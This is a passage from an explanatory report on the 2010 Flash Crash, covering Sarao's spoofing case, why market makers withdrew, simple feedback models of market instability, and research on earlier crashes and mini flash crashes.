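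A study of individual shares supports the general idea. In *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, Madhavan (2012) examined why the crash hit some securities harder than others, without taking a view on the trigger. He found that securities whose trading was already spread over more venues suffered disproportionately. Each venue has its own order book, and when the links between venues are imperfect, each book is effectively thinner. Exchange-traded funds fared worst even though their trading is less scattered than that of ordinary shares. Madhavan's explanation is that arbitrageurs couldn't tell what a fund was worth while the prices of the shares inside it were distorted. These explanations fit the shares and funds better than the E-mini, which trades on a single exchange.

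### The spoofer in Hounslow

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in Hounslow, in west London. American prosecutors and the CFTC accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders while intending to cancel them. The staff's 2010 report did not mention him.

If large sell orders appear a few price levels above the current price, a program that reads the order book may treat them as a sign that the price is about to fall, and lower its bids or sell. The spoofer who placed the orders can sell before the price drops and then buy back at a lower price. Sarao's program kept its false orders several price levels away from the best price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they almost never traded.

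The authorities alleged that Sarao ran this program from 12:17 to 2:40 on 6 May, keeping about $170 million to $200 million of orders in the book at a time, or 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders. His program replaced or changed these orders more than 19,000 times. A CFTC official said that his conduct was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance in the order book, which was one of the conditions that led to the crash. This is a much narrower claim than the headlines that called him the man who crashed the market.

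Sarao was extradited to the United States, and in November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. He agreed to give up about $12.9 million in trading gains, and the CFTC imposed a penalty of about $25.7 million. After he cooperated with prosecutors, a judge in Chicago sentenced him in January 2020 to the four months he had already served in a British prison and a year of home confinement. His plea established that he had spoofed the market for years, but prosecutors did not have to prove that he had caused the crash.

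Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin tested whether Navinder Sarao's spoofing could have caused the crash. Most studies of the crash use records of completed trades, which are of little help with spoofing because the false orders never trade. They used the full record of messages to the exchange for the E-mini and SPY, including changed and cancelled orders. They concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that he could not have foreseen it as a result of his actions. The data fitted the original account by SEC and CFTC staff, which blamed a large sale carried out clumsily in poor market conditions.

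The timing also counts against a large role for Sarao. By the authorities' own account, he had cancelled the false orders by 2:40, and the steepest part of the fall began at 2:41. He had also used similar methods on many other days without a crash. The strongest evidence for the prosecutors' case is that the E-mini, where he placed his false orders, lost a far larger share of its buy orders during the day than SPY did. Spoofing could have contributed to that difference, but there were other reasons for orders to thin in the E-mini, where traders react first to news about the whole market. Sarao probably made a fragile market a little more fragile, but the fund's program would have met an order book with too few buyers even without him.

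### Would it have happened at human speed?

Of the explanations for the crash, order-flow toxicity depends least on speed. If VPIN gave a warning before noon, people had more than two hours to check it and act, so time was less of a problem than the lack of a signal they trusted. Market makers on an old trading floor would also have backed away from customers who seemed better informed than they were.

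Sarao's method of spoofing required automation. He could not have moved his orders thousands of times by hand quickly enough to keep anyone from accepting them, and the programs he fooled reacted to quantities in the order book without knowing who had placed them. On a trading floor, people could see who was offering and test whether the offer was real by trying to buy. But his orders probably explain little of the fall.

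Speed is central to the arbitrage explanation. The E-mini's last plunge took only about 15 seconds, so a break of a few seconds in the link between markets was long enough to do damage. When people traded by hand, futures and share prices could stay out of line for longer than that, but prices moved more slowly, and traders would have had time to phone in a trade on a gap worth $500 a contract.

The large order would probably have pushed the price down at any speed. The economist Fischer Black argued in 1971, when exchanges were first considering full automation, that large orders would always move prices whatever the technology. Kirilenko and colleagues agreed with him in 2010 that markets can become fragile "irrespective of technology" when large traders want to sell more than intermediaries will hold and long-term buyers stay away. They added that new technology allows trading strategies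 that sometimes turn a large order's effect into a market-wide disruption.

Floor traders, like the HFTs, disliked holding large positions and would have tried to pass the contracts on, but they could not have passed 27,000 contracts around in 14 seconds. A broker selling for the fund by hand would probably have stopped to call the client after a 3 percent fall in four minutes. The fund's program had no instruction to stop, and it set its selling speed by trading volume, which the HFTs' trading raised.

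The same company had spread an earlier sale over more than five hours, and no crash followed. This is the closest thing to an experiment, but the order book may have been deeper that day, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the slower pace from that of a calmer market.

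## Why did buyers withdraw, and what brought them back?

The exchanges' records show that firms stopped buying on 6 May, but not why, so the SEC staff asked the firms. From June to mid-August 2010, teams of 20 or more people interviewed market makers, high-frequency traders, brokers, fund managers and the exchanges, often for several hours at a time. Berman said the staff first asked each firm how it normally traded, then went through what it had done that afternoon.

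The staff had expected to hear about clashing exchange rules, but the firms said these had not kept them from trading, since they sent their orders directly to each exchange. When a share moved too fast, the New York Stock Exchange let it trade only within certain price limits, and other exchanges did not. Several exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, where most exchange-traded funds are listed, under a rule that lets them bypass a rival that seems to be responding too slowly. Some firms had noticed delays in the public price feeds, but most relied on feeds from the exchanges themselves.

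In interviews weeks later, the firms told their regulator they had pulled back because prices were moving too fast, they were reaching their own limits, and they didn't trust the data they were seeing. They may have stressed caution to justify themselves, but blaming the exchanges' rules would have been a better excuse. That they didn't do so makes their account somewhat more believable. The interviews are stronger evidence about shares and funds than about the E-mini, which the CFTC studied mainly through trading records.

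### From automatic pause to human decision

A trading firm sets limits on its programs in advance, such as how far a price may move, how much the firm may hold and how much it may lose in a day. When the market crosses one of these limits, the program stops. CFTC and SEC staff said the pause is meant to give traders and risk managers time to assess the market before the firm resumes trading. The pause does not slow other traders. Firms can also leave the market much faster than they return, because a program can stop instantly but a person has to decide to restart it.

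Staff at each firm then had to work out whether the prices were real. A bad data feed can make a share appear to halve in price, and a program that acts on that price will keep trading at the wrong price until somebody notices. The firms told the regulators' staff that the integrity of their data was their main concern. As Berman described their reasoning, they couldn't trade if the data were wrong, and if the data were right they didn't necessarily want to. A firm that found its prices were accurate still had to decide whether to buy in a falling market.

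Firms also told the staff that they had worried the exchanges would cancel one side of a trade and leave them with the other. Suppose a firm buys 10,000 shares at $47.40 and sells them a minute later at $55, for a profit of $76,000. If the exchange then cancels the purchase as an obvious error but lets the sale stand, the firm owes 10,000 shares that it doesn't have. If the price is back at $61.50 by then, buying them costs $65,000 more than the firm received.

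Some firms feared a disaster they hadn't heard about yet, because prices were falling in so many kinds of securities at once. This is usually a sensible inference, since a broad fall suggests that many people have independently reached the same judgment. But on 6 May the falls came largely from selling in the E-mini market. Arbitrageurs spread that selling to other markets by buying E-minis and selling shares and index funds against them.

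Unlike Hayek's tin users, who could respond to a price without knowing why it had changed, the market makers needed to know why prices were falling. Their job was to buy if the fall was an error and to stand aside if it wasn't, and they couldn't tell which it was from the price.

The firms that went back to trading by hand couldn't keep up with the volume. Almost 8,000 different stocks and funds traded in the United States that day. Index funds were especially hard to price by hand because traders also needed reliable prices for the shares inside them.

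### Procter & Gamble at a 23 percent discount

Procter & Gamble fell 36 percent to a low of $39.37, so its 2:40 price was about $61.50. A minute before the low, it was down 23 percent, at about $47.40. Someone who bought then and held until the price returned to $61.50 would have made $14.10 a share, or 30 percent.

But the buyer would first have seen the price fall another $8. On 10,000 shares, that is a loss of about $80,000 in about a minute, which might have tripped the firm's loss limit and forced it to sell. The rebound over the next five minutes would have made the purchase profitable if the firm still held the shares.

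The possibility of cancellation made buying less attractive still. Let p be the chance that the fall reflects real bad news, and suppose the share would then settle at $30, a loss of $17.40 for the buyer. Let c be the chance that the exchange cancels the purchase if the fall turns out to be a mistake. The expected profit per share is

(1 − p)(1 − c) × $14.10 − p × $17.40

If the buyer puts the chance of bad news at 20 percent and doesn't expect a cancellation, the purchase is worth $7.80 a share on average. If the buyer still puts the chance of bad news at 20 percent but expects a 70 percent chance of cancellation if the price was wrong, the purchase loses slightly on average. Cancellation would take away the buyer's gain, but if the news is real, the trade stands and the buyer takes the loss.

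The exchanges canceled only trades at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price, so purchases of Procter & Gamble at $47.40, or even at $39.37, stood. But the exchanges agreed on that threshold after the close, so nobody could have relied on it at 2:46.

Berman called the share at a 23 percent discount "the deal of the century" and could not understand why so few people bought it. He concluded that people didn't know what was happening or weren't confident enough to act. He also wondered whether trading had become so fast and complex that only the most sophisticated firms could manage it. But the sophisticated firms that withdrew had direct data feeds and their own routing software, so that explanation seems too kind to them.

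Buyers were scarce mainly because these firms had nobody with both a firm view of a company's value and permission to risk money on it at once. Speed mattered little, since any of them could have bought Procter & Gamble within a fraction of a second. A long-term investor could have valued the company that morning and left an order to buy at 20 percent below the market. Few seem to have done so, at least not in large enough amounts, perhaps because such an order would also trade if the price fell on real bad news.

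### Pauses that did not coincide

Each firm's decision to stop was reasonable on its own. Berman compared the result to a stadium, where everybody can see the field if all the spectators stand or all sit, but not if half stand and half sit. Each firm had set its own limits, so their programs stopped at different moments.

This can deepen a fall. In an invented example, ten firms each stand ready to buy 10,000 shares for every percentage point the price drops, and somebody sells 300,000 shares by market order.

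| What the firms do | Fall in price | Shares still unsold |
|---|---|---|
| All ten keep buying | 3% | 0 |
| Five stop after a 2% fall, three more after 3%, two keep buying | 5.5% | 0 |
| The exchange halts all trading after a 2% fall | 2% | 100,000 |

In the middle row, the first 200,000 shares push the price down 2 percent, just as they would if no firm had stopped buying. The five remaining firms buy the next 50,000 as the price falls another percentage point. Only two firms are left to buy the last 50,000, and the price falls a further 2.5 points before they have bought them all. Every firm that stopped has protected itself, but the seller gets a much worse price than if none had stopped.

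The stadium comparison leaves out the sellers. If all ten firms had stopped buying after a 2 percent fall while the exchange stayed open, the remaining 100,000 shares would have sold to whatever bids were left, possibly for a cent each. Market makers can therefore pause together safely only if sellers have to pause too, and only the exchanges can make them. The SEC's first remedy, approved within a few months, paused trading on every exchange at once in any large company's stock that moved 10 percent in five minutes.

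### No duty to stay

The E-mini's electronic order book took orders from anyone on the same terms, and HFTs made markets in it because doing so was usually profitable. No trader there had an obligation to keep buying, unlike the specialists on the old trading floor.

In the stock market, these obligations had weakened over the previous decade, partly because of regulators. According to InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?*, the SEC had adopted rules to encourage competition after abuses by Nasdaq market makers in the 1990s and NYSE specialists in the 2000s. Market making became less profitable, and automated firms took over more of it.

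Berman's team studied 17 high-frequency trading firms that accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the dollar volume on 6 May, about their usual share. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 p.m., their aggressive trades shifted from roughly equal buying and selling to more selling than buying, as did aggressive trades across the market. After 2:45 they traded much less.

Schapiro, the SEC's chair, asked that September whether firms that make markets in calm trading should also have a duty to help steady them in a crisis, according to InvestmentNews' *Stricter rules may be needed for high-frequency traders*. A year after the crash, she said that 6 May had been a "very profitable day" for HFTs and that they had taken liquidity rather than provided it, according to *SEC Chairman* (2011) from ICI, the trade association for mutual funds. But Berman's figures show that about half of the HFTs' orders that day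 traded passively, and so supplied liquidity.

A market-making duty would have to be demanding to make a difference. Registered market makers in shares already had to post bids, but they could meet that duty with stub quotes of one cent. In the E-mini, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought during the fall. If the 16 HFT accounts had been obliged to absorb all of these, they would have ended up with an average of nearly 1,900 contracts each, worth about $100 million. In fact, together they never held more than about 4,000, or 250 each. Firms would accept such a duty only in return for something valuable, which is why specialists were given privileges.

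### What brought the buyers back

The exchange's five-second pause is the obvious candidate for what brought buyers back to the E-mini. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC, told senators two weeks after the crash that the price began to move back up after the pause, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010). Five seconds is long enough to interrupt the hot-potato trading and let people who already wanted to buy post their orders before the next sell order arrives, though it is far too short to find out whether there is bad news.

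Long-term buyers were already buying at ten times their usual rate before the pause, but Berman said they could not keep up with the fund's selling. Their buying after the pause mattered more than any drop in the fund's selling, since its program sold about 40,000 more contracts, worth some $2.2 billion, while the price was rising. Whoever bought these contracts must have thought they were cheap. Bargain hunting and the pause are therefore compatible explanations for the recovery, since a short pause helps only if somebody is ready to buy.

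Individual shares had no common pause in trading, and many kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. CFTC and SEC staff attributed the shares' later recovery to firms having had time to react and to verify their data and systems. The timing supports this. Many firms' programs stopped at about 2:45, Procter & Gamble and Kraft reached their lows two to three minutes later, and most shares were back at ordinary prices by about 3:00. If a rising E-mini had been enough to bring buyers back, individual shares should have started rising when it did.

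The checks therefore seem to have taken from about two minutes to a quarter of an hour, while the E-mini's final plunge took 15 seconds. This is only a rough measure of correction time, because some firms may have finished checking early and waited to see whether the E-mini's recovery would last. Watching the E-mini was probably part of the check, since a rebound in the whole index made an unknown disaster less likely.

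### Did the market heal itself?

The case that the market recovered on its own is strong for share prices. No official told anyone to buy. Schapiro told the senators that none of the market-wide circuit breakers, the rules that halt all share trading after a very large fall, had tripped. Thousands of prices returned to sensible levels within about 20 minutes because traders made their own checks and decided to trade again. This is decentralized order in Hayek's sense, and it returned about as fast as people could verify things.

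The idea that the market healed itself doesn't easily explain why the E-mini's fall, which had been getting steeper, ended just when a preset rule stopped trading. That may be a coincidence, though it would be a remarkable one. The recovery also didn't help people who had sold at the bottom, such as a shareholder whose stop-loss order sold at a penny before the price went back to $40. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator had to undo that trade.

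Rules and officials can explain only part of the recovery. The trading pause can explain the turn in the E-mini, but not the $2.2 billion of buying that followed, or the recovery in shares, which came minutes later without a market-wide halt. The trade cancellations came after the close, long after prices had recovered, so they can't have brought any buyers back, and the prospect of them had helped to keep some buyers away.

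Jim Bunning, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that held the hearing, called the trade cancellations arbitrary and said they amounted to a bailout for sellers who had chosen to use market orders. He had a point about the sellers' choice, but small investors who placed stop-loss orders are unlikely to have expected a market with no bids, and officials reversed only the most extreme losses.

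Traders brought share prices back, officials returned some of the money, and the pause probably helped the E-mini to turn, though nobody can measure how much. The traders also needed enough time before the close to finish their checks. The steep part of the fall began at 2:41, more than an hour before the share market closed at 4:00. If it had begun at 3:55, many shares might have closed near their lows, and mutual funds, which use closing prices to value their holdings, would have had to decide whether to trust those prices.

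## When does faster reaction make a market less stable?

Nobody can rerun 6 May 2010 with slower traders, so we cannot isolate the effect of speed from the records. Models can show when faster reaction makes a market less stable, and three of them are simple enough to work out by hand. Their numbers are invented for illustration, not estimated from market data.

### Reacting to old prices

Suppose a share trades below its true value, and x(t) is the gap in cents at step t. Traders who see the gap buy, and their buying pushes the price up by a fraction g of the gap. But the prices they see are d steps old, so

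x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t−d)

In this table, a gap of 100 cents opens at step 0 and the traders respond with g = 0.8. A negative number means the price has overshot and is now above the value.

| Step | No delay | Delay of one step | Delay of two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | −60 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | −76 | −60 |
| 5 | 0 | −28 | −140 |
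| 6 | 0 | 33 | −156 |
| 7 | 0 | 55 | −108 |
| 8 | 0 | 29 | 4 |
| 9 | 0 | −15 | 129 |
| 10 | 0 | −38 | 215 |

Without a delay, the gap has almost closed after two steps. With a delay of one step, 20 cents of the gap remain at step 2, but the traders are still responding to the 100 cents they last saw and push the price 60 cents too high. The swings die out slowly. With a delay of two steps, the traders keep buying for longer after the gap has closed, and each swing is larger than the one before.

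The error dies out only if g is below 2 with no delay, 1 with a one-step delay, 0.618 with a two-step delay and about 0.15 with a ten-step delay.

If the traders buy continuously, closing the gap at a rate r per second on prices τ seconds old, the price settles only if r times τ is below π/2, or about 1.57. Traders who close a tenth of the gap per second on five-second-old prices have a product of 0.5, so the error dies out. If they react ten times as strongly to the same five-second-old prices, the product is 5 and the price swings ever more widely. If the prices also reach them ten times sooner, the product is back to 0.5, and the market follows its original path at ten times the pace. In this model, faster trading makes the market unstable only when the delay in price information doesn't shrink enough to keep the product below π/2.

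Traders' combined reaction can be too strong even if none of them is reckless. If ten firms each buy enough to close a fifth of the gap, without seeing one another's incoming orders, g is 2 and the price never settles even without a delay. Limit orders give some protection, because a firm that knows a share is worth $50 can set $50 as the most it will pay, and its orders then can't push the price any higher. The danger is greater among traders who infer a share's value from recent prices, as most share traders partly do.

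### Errors that grow until somebody checks

On 6 May, outdated prices mattered less than the time firms needed to check whether new prices were real. While firms are checking, an error can grow by triggering stop-loss orders and leading traders to cancel bids.

Suppose a share is 10 cents too cheap, the error grows by 1 percent a second, and people need five minutes to check it. Nobody would notice the growth from one second to the next, but the error doubles about every 70 seconds and reaches about $2 after five minutes.

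| During the five minutes | Error at the end |
|---|---|
| Trading never pauses | $1.98 |
| Trading pauses for five seconds after the first minute, then the error grows as before | $1.88 |
| Trading pauses for five seconds after the first minute, then the error grows half as fast | $0.59 |
| Trading stops after the first minute until people have finished checking | $0.18 |

The long halt stops the error from growing while people check. The five-second pause stops the growth for only five seconds, so it has little effect unless traders behave differently afterwards. If the pause in the E-mini reversed the fall in price, it did so by changing what traders did next.

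The E-mini fell about nine times as fast in the last 15 seconds of its decline as in the four minutes before. An error that feeds on itself would produce this acceleration, but so would steady selling into a thinning order book.

Programs also remove errors, so the 1 percent growth is a net figure. For example, panic selling might add 3 percent a second to the error while programs that buy cheap shares remove 2 percent. If both the selling and the buying happen twice as fast, the rates become 6 and 4 percent, and the error grows by 2 percent a second. In the five minutes people still need to respond, it becomes 380 times as large instead of 20. If the buying were stronger than the selling, the same doubling of speed would clear the error in half the time. Faster trading therefore magnifies the effect of whichever force is stronger.

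### Selling in step with volume

The fund's program, which aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's volume, created a different loop, because its own sales raised the volume. Let S(t) be the contracts it sells in minute t, and B the volume that would have traded anyway. Let m be the volume that each contract it sells brings about, counting the sale itself and every resale that follows from it. Then

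S(t+1) = 0.09 × (B + m·S(t))

The product 0.09m is the loop gain, the number of extra contracts the program sells next minute for each contract it sells this minute. If the gain is below 1, selling settles at a steady pace. If it is above 1, which requires m above about 11, selling accelerates every minute until the program has nothing left to sell. Here is the sale of 75,000 contracts with B set at 20,000 a minute.

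| m | Loop gain | Pace of selling | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | Settles near 2,000 a minute | About 38 minutes |
| 5 | 0.45 | Settles near 3,300 a minute | About 24 minutes |
| 12 | 1.08 | Passes 10,000 a minute in the fifth minute and keeps rising | About 8 minutes |

m counts only trades that would not have happened without the fund's sales, so dividing the market's volume on 6 May by those sales does not estimate it. That ratio is about 11 for any program that hits a 9 percent target (1 divided by 0.09), even one that caused none of the other trading. Investors were already trading heavily on the news from Europe, so the gain over the whole sale was almost certainly below 1, though it may have been higher during the hot-potato seconds.

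Even with a gain below 1, the program sells about 65 percent faster when m is 5 than when m is 1. High-speed trading raises m because intermediaries can resell a contract several times within a minute. A minimum price or a fixed finishing time in the program's instructions would have limited the effect at any value of m.

### Why buyers might stay away

Economists have built fuller models of why buyers disappear, most of which give speed no role. *Liquidity and Market Crashes* (Huang and Wang, 2008) assumes that there is no news and that half of the traders need to sell exactly what the other half need to buy. If everyone could be in the market all the time at no cost, the trades would match and the price would not move.

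But traders in the model pay a fixed cost each time they enter the market, so they wait until they are far from the position they want. While they wait, they carry risks they cannot pass on, which makes all of them less willing to hold shares. Sellers therefore want to sell more, and buyers want to buy less. When traders enter the market, there are more sellers than buyers, and the price drops suddenly without any news.

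The model explains one-sided selling without news, but it fits the aftermath of 6 May poorly. Huang and Wang wanted to explain crashes with slow recoveries, such as that of 1987, after which companies bought back their own cheap shares over many months. The E-mini, by contrast, regained its losses in minutes. The evidence for the model is also indirect. Other researchers had found that less liquid shares earn higher average returns, as the model predicts, but many other theories predict this too.

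Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2007), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, look at traders who buy with borrowed money. A lender won't finance the full price of a security, and the part that traders must cover themselves is the margin. In October 1987, the margin on a stock-index futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. A trader with $15 million could hold 3,000 contracts before the increase and 1,000 after it, so a trader who was at the limit and had no more money had to sell 2,000. Such sales push prices down, which makes lenders more nervous and raises margins further. The lower prices also cause losses for everyone who still holds the contracts, and some of them then have to sell as well.

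Lenders do not always make a price drop worse. If they know that a price has fallen only because buyers are briefly absent, the low price makes the loan safer, and they can lower margins. They raise margins when they can't tell a temporary shortage of buyers from bad news. Market makers had the same difficulty on 6 May.

This theory has more evidence behind it. Margins on S&P 500 futures rose in the crises of 1987, 1990 and 1998. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also cite a study of convertible bonds, whose prices moved away from their underlying value after the hedge funds that normally trade them lost capital. Another study found that shares handled by the same NYSE specialist firm tended to become hard to trade at the same time, especially if the firm had little capital. But margins rose over several days after the 1987 crash, while the E-mini fell within minutes in 2010. The firms' own limits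 on losses and holdings probably forced them to cut back their trading in 2010, as lenders had done more slowly in 1987.

In *Market opacity and fragility* (2025), markets become fragile when traders cannot see the orders that arrived before theirs. According to a summary from IESE, a Spanish business school, some investors have to trade early, and later investors could absorb the pressure if they understood the initial imbalance. If they don't understand it, they become cautious, and illiquidity can reinforce itself. In this theory, investors as a whole gain when traders can see more of the order flow or when more dealers are always present. The E-mini's order book was anonymous, so its traders had a similarly limited view of the order flow.

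### What order books show

Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2019), in *Endogenous Liquidity Crises*, tested part of the feedback loop directly, using about 160 days of order book records for four European futures contracts from September 2016 to April 2017. They compared how far the price had moved over roughly the last 1,000 seconds with what happened to the waiting orders in the next 50 seconds. After large moves in either direction, traders canceled more orders and traded against more of those that remained, so the book thinned. In the EURO STOXX contract, a future on large eurozone companies, the correlation between the size of the trend and the flow of orders into the book was about −0.3, which is weak but in the direction that makes a market less stable.

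Fosset and colleagues simulated such a loop to find out whether it could empty an order book. Programs placed orders at random, and the rate of cancellation rose with the square of the recent price trend. A very deep book apparently never emptied when the feedback was below a critical strength, but always emptied eventually when it was above. The researchers conjectured that this threshold exists but could not prove it.

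In the simulation, weaker feedback was enough to destabilize the market when traders judged the trend over a shorter period. This supports the case against speed, since a trader who looks only at the last few seconds will mistake more small movements for danger. But the result comes from the simulation, not the futures data. The researchers also wrote that delays could be strongly destabilizing, and left the study of delays for later work.

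Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen then extended their records to February 2020 for two contracts. In *Non-parametric Estimation of Quadratic Hawkes Processes for Order Book Events* (2020), they estimated what share of order book activity was a response to other recent activity. Only 19 percent of events in the EURO STOXX contract, and 17 percent in the future on German government bonds, had an outside cause. Each outside event therefore led, on average, to between five and six events including itself, which corresponds to a loop gain of a little over 0.8. They took this as a sign that markets operate close to instability, though they could not explain what would keep a market there.

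A loop gain of 0.8 is less alarming than it sounds, because direct responses to price moves made up only 5 to 7 percent of the activity. Most of the rest was orders that followed other orders, which can happen for harmless reasons, such as a trader replacing a canceled order. News can also set off a burst of orders that only appear to trigger one another.

*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (Novotny, September 2026) simulates a market in which some traders post orders around a weighted mix of the asset's true value and its current price, and varies the weights. Other traders follow trends, and a third group has bought with borrowed money and must sell if its own stake becomes too small. When the waiting orders depended only on true value, holders with positions worth eight times their own money never had to sell. When the orders depended only on the current price, one side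 of the order book was empty about two-thirds of the time, with no outside shock.

Novotny found no sharp threshold. A crisis broke out in 4 of 16 runs with a weight of 30 percent on value, in 6 runs with 15 percent, and in all 16 with 5 percent. If real markets behave like this, regulators can't rule out crises by keeping markets on one side of a threshold. Simulations by Fosset and colleagues suggest that there is a sharp threshold, but they used a different kind of feedback, and neither study fitted its simulated market to a real one.

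The crises also depended on how far the price could fall before borrowers had to sell. Someone who owns $100 of the asset, owes $87.50 on it, and must keep a stake of at least 10 percent has to sell after the price falls about 2.8 percent. A smaller fall forces a sale if the lender demands a larger stake or the owner has borrowed more.

The run in Novotny's study that most resembles 6 May is a comparison case in which he fixed the waiting orders to the true value and had an outside seller dump a large quantity. Some borrowers had to sell during the dump but none afterwards, and the price returned to its starting level. However, the simulated traders knew the true value, whereas traders in 2010 had to work it out. The model also counts time in orders rather than seconds, so it cannot show whether faster trading would have made any difference.

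### The case for speed

Faster traders can also correct pricing errors sooner. As arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY got faster, prices that were out of line lasted for less time. In the model with delayed prices, cutting the delay from two steps to none raises the limit on g from 0.618 to 2, so traders can react more strongly without making the market unstable.

Huang and Wang's theory also favors automation, at least on ordinary days. In their model, crashes come from the cost of being present in the market, and a program can watch hundreds of shares all day for much less than a person can. But on 6 May that cost rose just when firms' presence mattered, because they didn't trust the prices.

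Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, give some evidence against blaming fast reactions. They studied 100 heavily traded American shares in 2014 and 2021, looking for moves of more than 0.8 percent in under 1.5 seconds. The spread had usually begun to widen before such a move. The biggest jumps in the quotes tended to come with little trading, whereas heavier trading should have gone with bigger jumps if traders had been provoking one another. Most of the events happened around the start and end of regular trading hours, when few orders are waiting. They concluded that brief shortages of liquidity were the main cause, and that people or programs could create one by canceling orders.

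But canceling an order is also a reaction, and programs do it faster than people. The researchers didn't have the full order books, so they couldn't see who had canceled orders or why. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against a chain reaction of trades than against a rapid withdrawal of orders.

The favorable and unfavorable findings may both be right. Fast traders may correct small pricing errors, as the work of Brogaard and colleagues suggests, but withdraw when errors are large. Speed would then make most days steadier and a few days worse, and its net effect would depend on how often the bad days occur and how much they cost.

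## Have there been other crashes like it, before and since?

If faster trading makes most days steadier and a few days worse, the history of crashes should show some sign of it. Share prices also crashed before algorithmic trading, so comparing old crashes with recent ones can show which features appeared only after it began. The comparison is rough because trading rules, trading costs and the number of exchanges changed over the same decades.

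### Crashes at human speed

On Monday 28 May 1962, the Dow fell 5.7 percent, its largest loss in points since 1929. No single piece of news accounted for the fall. The index rose 4.7 percent the next day and, after a holiday, closed on Thursday slightly above its level of the previous Friday. The 2010 crash followed much the same pattern, but in about half an hour instead of three trading days.

People did all the trading in 1962, and their slowness caused its own problems. So many orders arrived that the paper tape on which the exchange reported prices fell more than two hours behind. Investors who phoned their brokers that afternoon were deciding whether to sell based on prices from before lunch. Traders who react to old prices tend to overshoot, and few modern markets have had a delay that long.

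On 19 October 1987, the Dow fell 22.6 percent. Many pension funds and other institutions were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling stock-index futures as prices fell to limit losses. Computers worked out how many contracts to sell, but people on the trading floors carried out the sales. The presidential task force on the crash, led by Nicholas Brady, put much of the blame on this mechanical selling, which continued however low prices fell. The mutual fund's program in 2010 also sold without regard to price.

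The 1987 crash was not a flash crash, because the Dow took more than a year to regain its earlier level. Investors also had reasons to sell, including rising interest rates. But the crash shows that selling by fixed rules can overwhelm buyers even when people carry out the trades, and can do far more damage than the 2010 crash did.

### How often prices break down

Two famous crashes are too few to show whether crashes have become more common. In *Market quality breakdowns in equities*, Gao and Mizrach (2016) counted less famous ones across the US share market from 1993 to 2013. They defined a breakdown as an extreme price fall that reverses within the same trading day, and measured it using the best bids and offers on all exchanges.

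On an average day from 1993 to 2013, 1.03 percent of shares broke down. The average for 2010 to 2013 was only 0.34 percent, which implies about 1.2 percent for 1993 to 2009 if every year is weighted equally. Extreme rises that reversed were as frequent as falls. Both became significantly rarer after Regulation NMS, a set of rules the SEC adopted in 2005 to link the competing US exchanges.

Sudden falls that reverse within the day therefore became rarer as machines took over trading. This is the best evidence that fast markets do not break down more often, but the size of the decline is uncertain. In an earlier working paper, *Market Quality Breakdowns in Equities*, Gao and Mizrach put the average for 1993 to 2011 at 0.64 percent. Adding two quiet years could not raise that to the later version's 1.03 percent, so they must have changed how they counted. Both versions show the decline after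 Regulation NMS.

Faster trading may not be the reason breakdowns became rarer. After May 2010, the SEC's new trading pauses would have interrupted some falls before they became extreme. In the working paper, Gao and Mizrach reported that breakdowns were more likely when high-frequency trading surged and when shares moved together more than usual. In the published article, they found that high-frequency trading helped to predict how closely shares would move together. Machine trading may therefore have made breakdowns rarer on average but more likely to hit many shares at once.

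### Crashes that last less than a second

A daily count can miss price moves that end before anyone sees them. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for such moves. Their definition came from co-author Hunsader's firm, Nanex, and became the standard one, which Henrichs and colleagues also used. The price must move more than 0.8 percent within 1.5 seconds and change at least ten times in the same direction without reversing. Johnson and Zhao's team found 18,520 events, more than ten per trading day. Rises were about as frequent as falls, and some events lasted only 25 milliseconds.

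Johnson and colleagues argued that people play no part in the shortest of these events. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to see that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a problem and act. The sizes of events lasting more than a second fitted a power law, in which each doubling of size makes an event rarer by the same factor. The fit broke down when they included falls shorter than about 650 milliseconds or rises shorter than about 950. They took these durations as the boundary between a market of people and machines and a market of machines alone.

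Their explanation is crowding. Suppose N traders choose their next move by looking for patterns in the last m price changes. In the model there are 2^(m+1) different strategies. When strategies outnumber traders, few traders use the same one. When traders outnumber strategies, many of them buy or sell together by accident. The typical size of a price swing, σ, is approximately

σ ≈ √(N × (1 − N/2^(m+1))) without crowding, and at least N/√(3 × 2^(m+1)) with crowding.

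With 1,000 traders who look at the last ten price changes, there are 2,048 strategies and σ is about 23. If they look at only the last three changes, there are 16 strategies and σ is at least 144. Programs that must act within milliseconds have little time to process information, so more of them should end up using the same strategies.

The model fits the finding that very short events are common. But the researchers had no data on who was trading, so the evidence for crowding is indirect. The sizes of events could also change at around one second because a single large order can empty several price levels in milliseconds, while a slower fall usually needs a series of separate decisions.

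Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, blamed mini flash crashes on the way orders travel between exchanges. They examined 5,140 events that met Nanex's definition, from September to November 2008 and May 2010. These four months had the most events and accounted for more than a quarter of those reported from 2006 to 2011. On average, the price moved 2.45 percent in about 0.4 seconds, over 19 trades totaling about 14,000 shares.

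Regulation NMS stops an exchange from trading at a worse price than the best quote on another exchange, but it protects only the best quote on each one. With an intermarket sweep order, a trader tells an exchange to fill the order at once without checking prices elsewhere, because the trader is sending orders at the same time to take the best quotes on the other exchanges.

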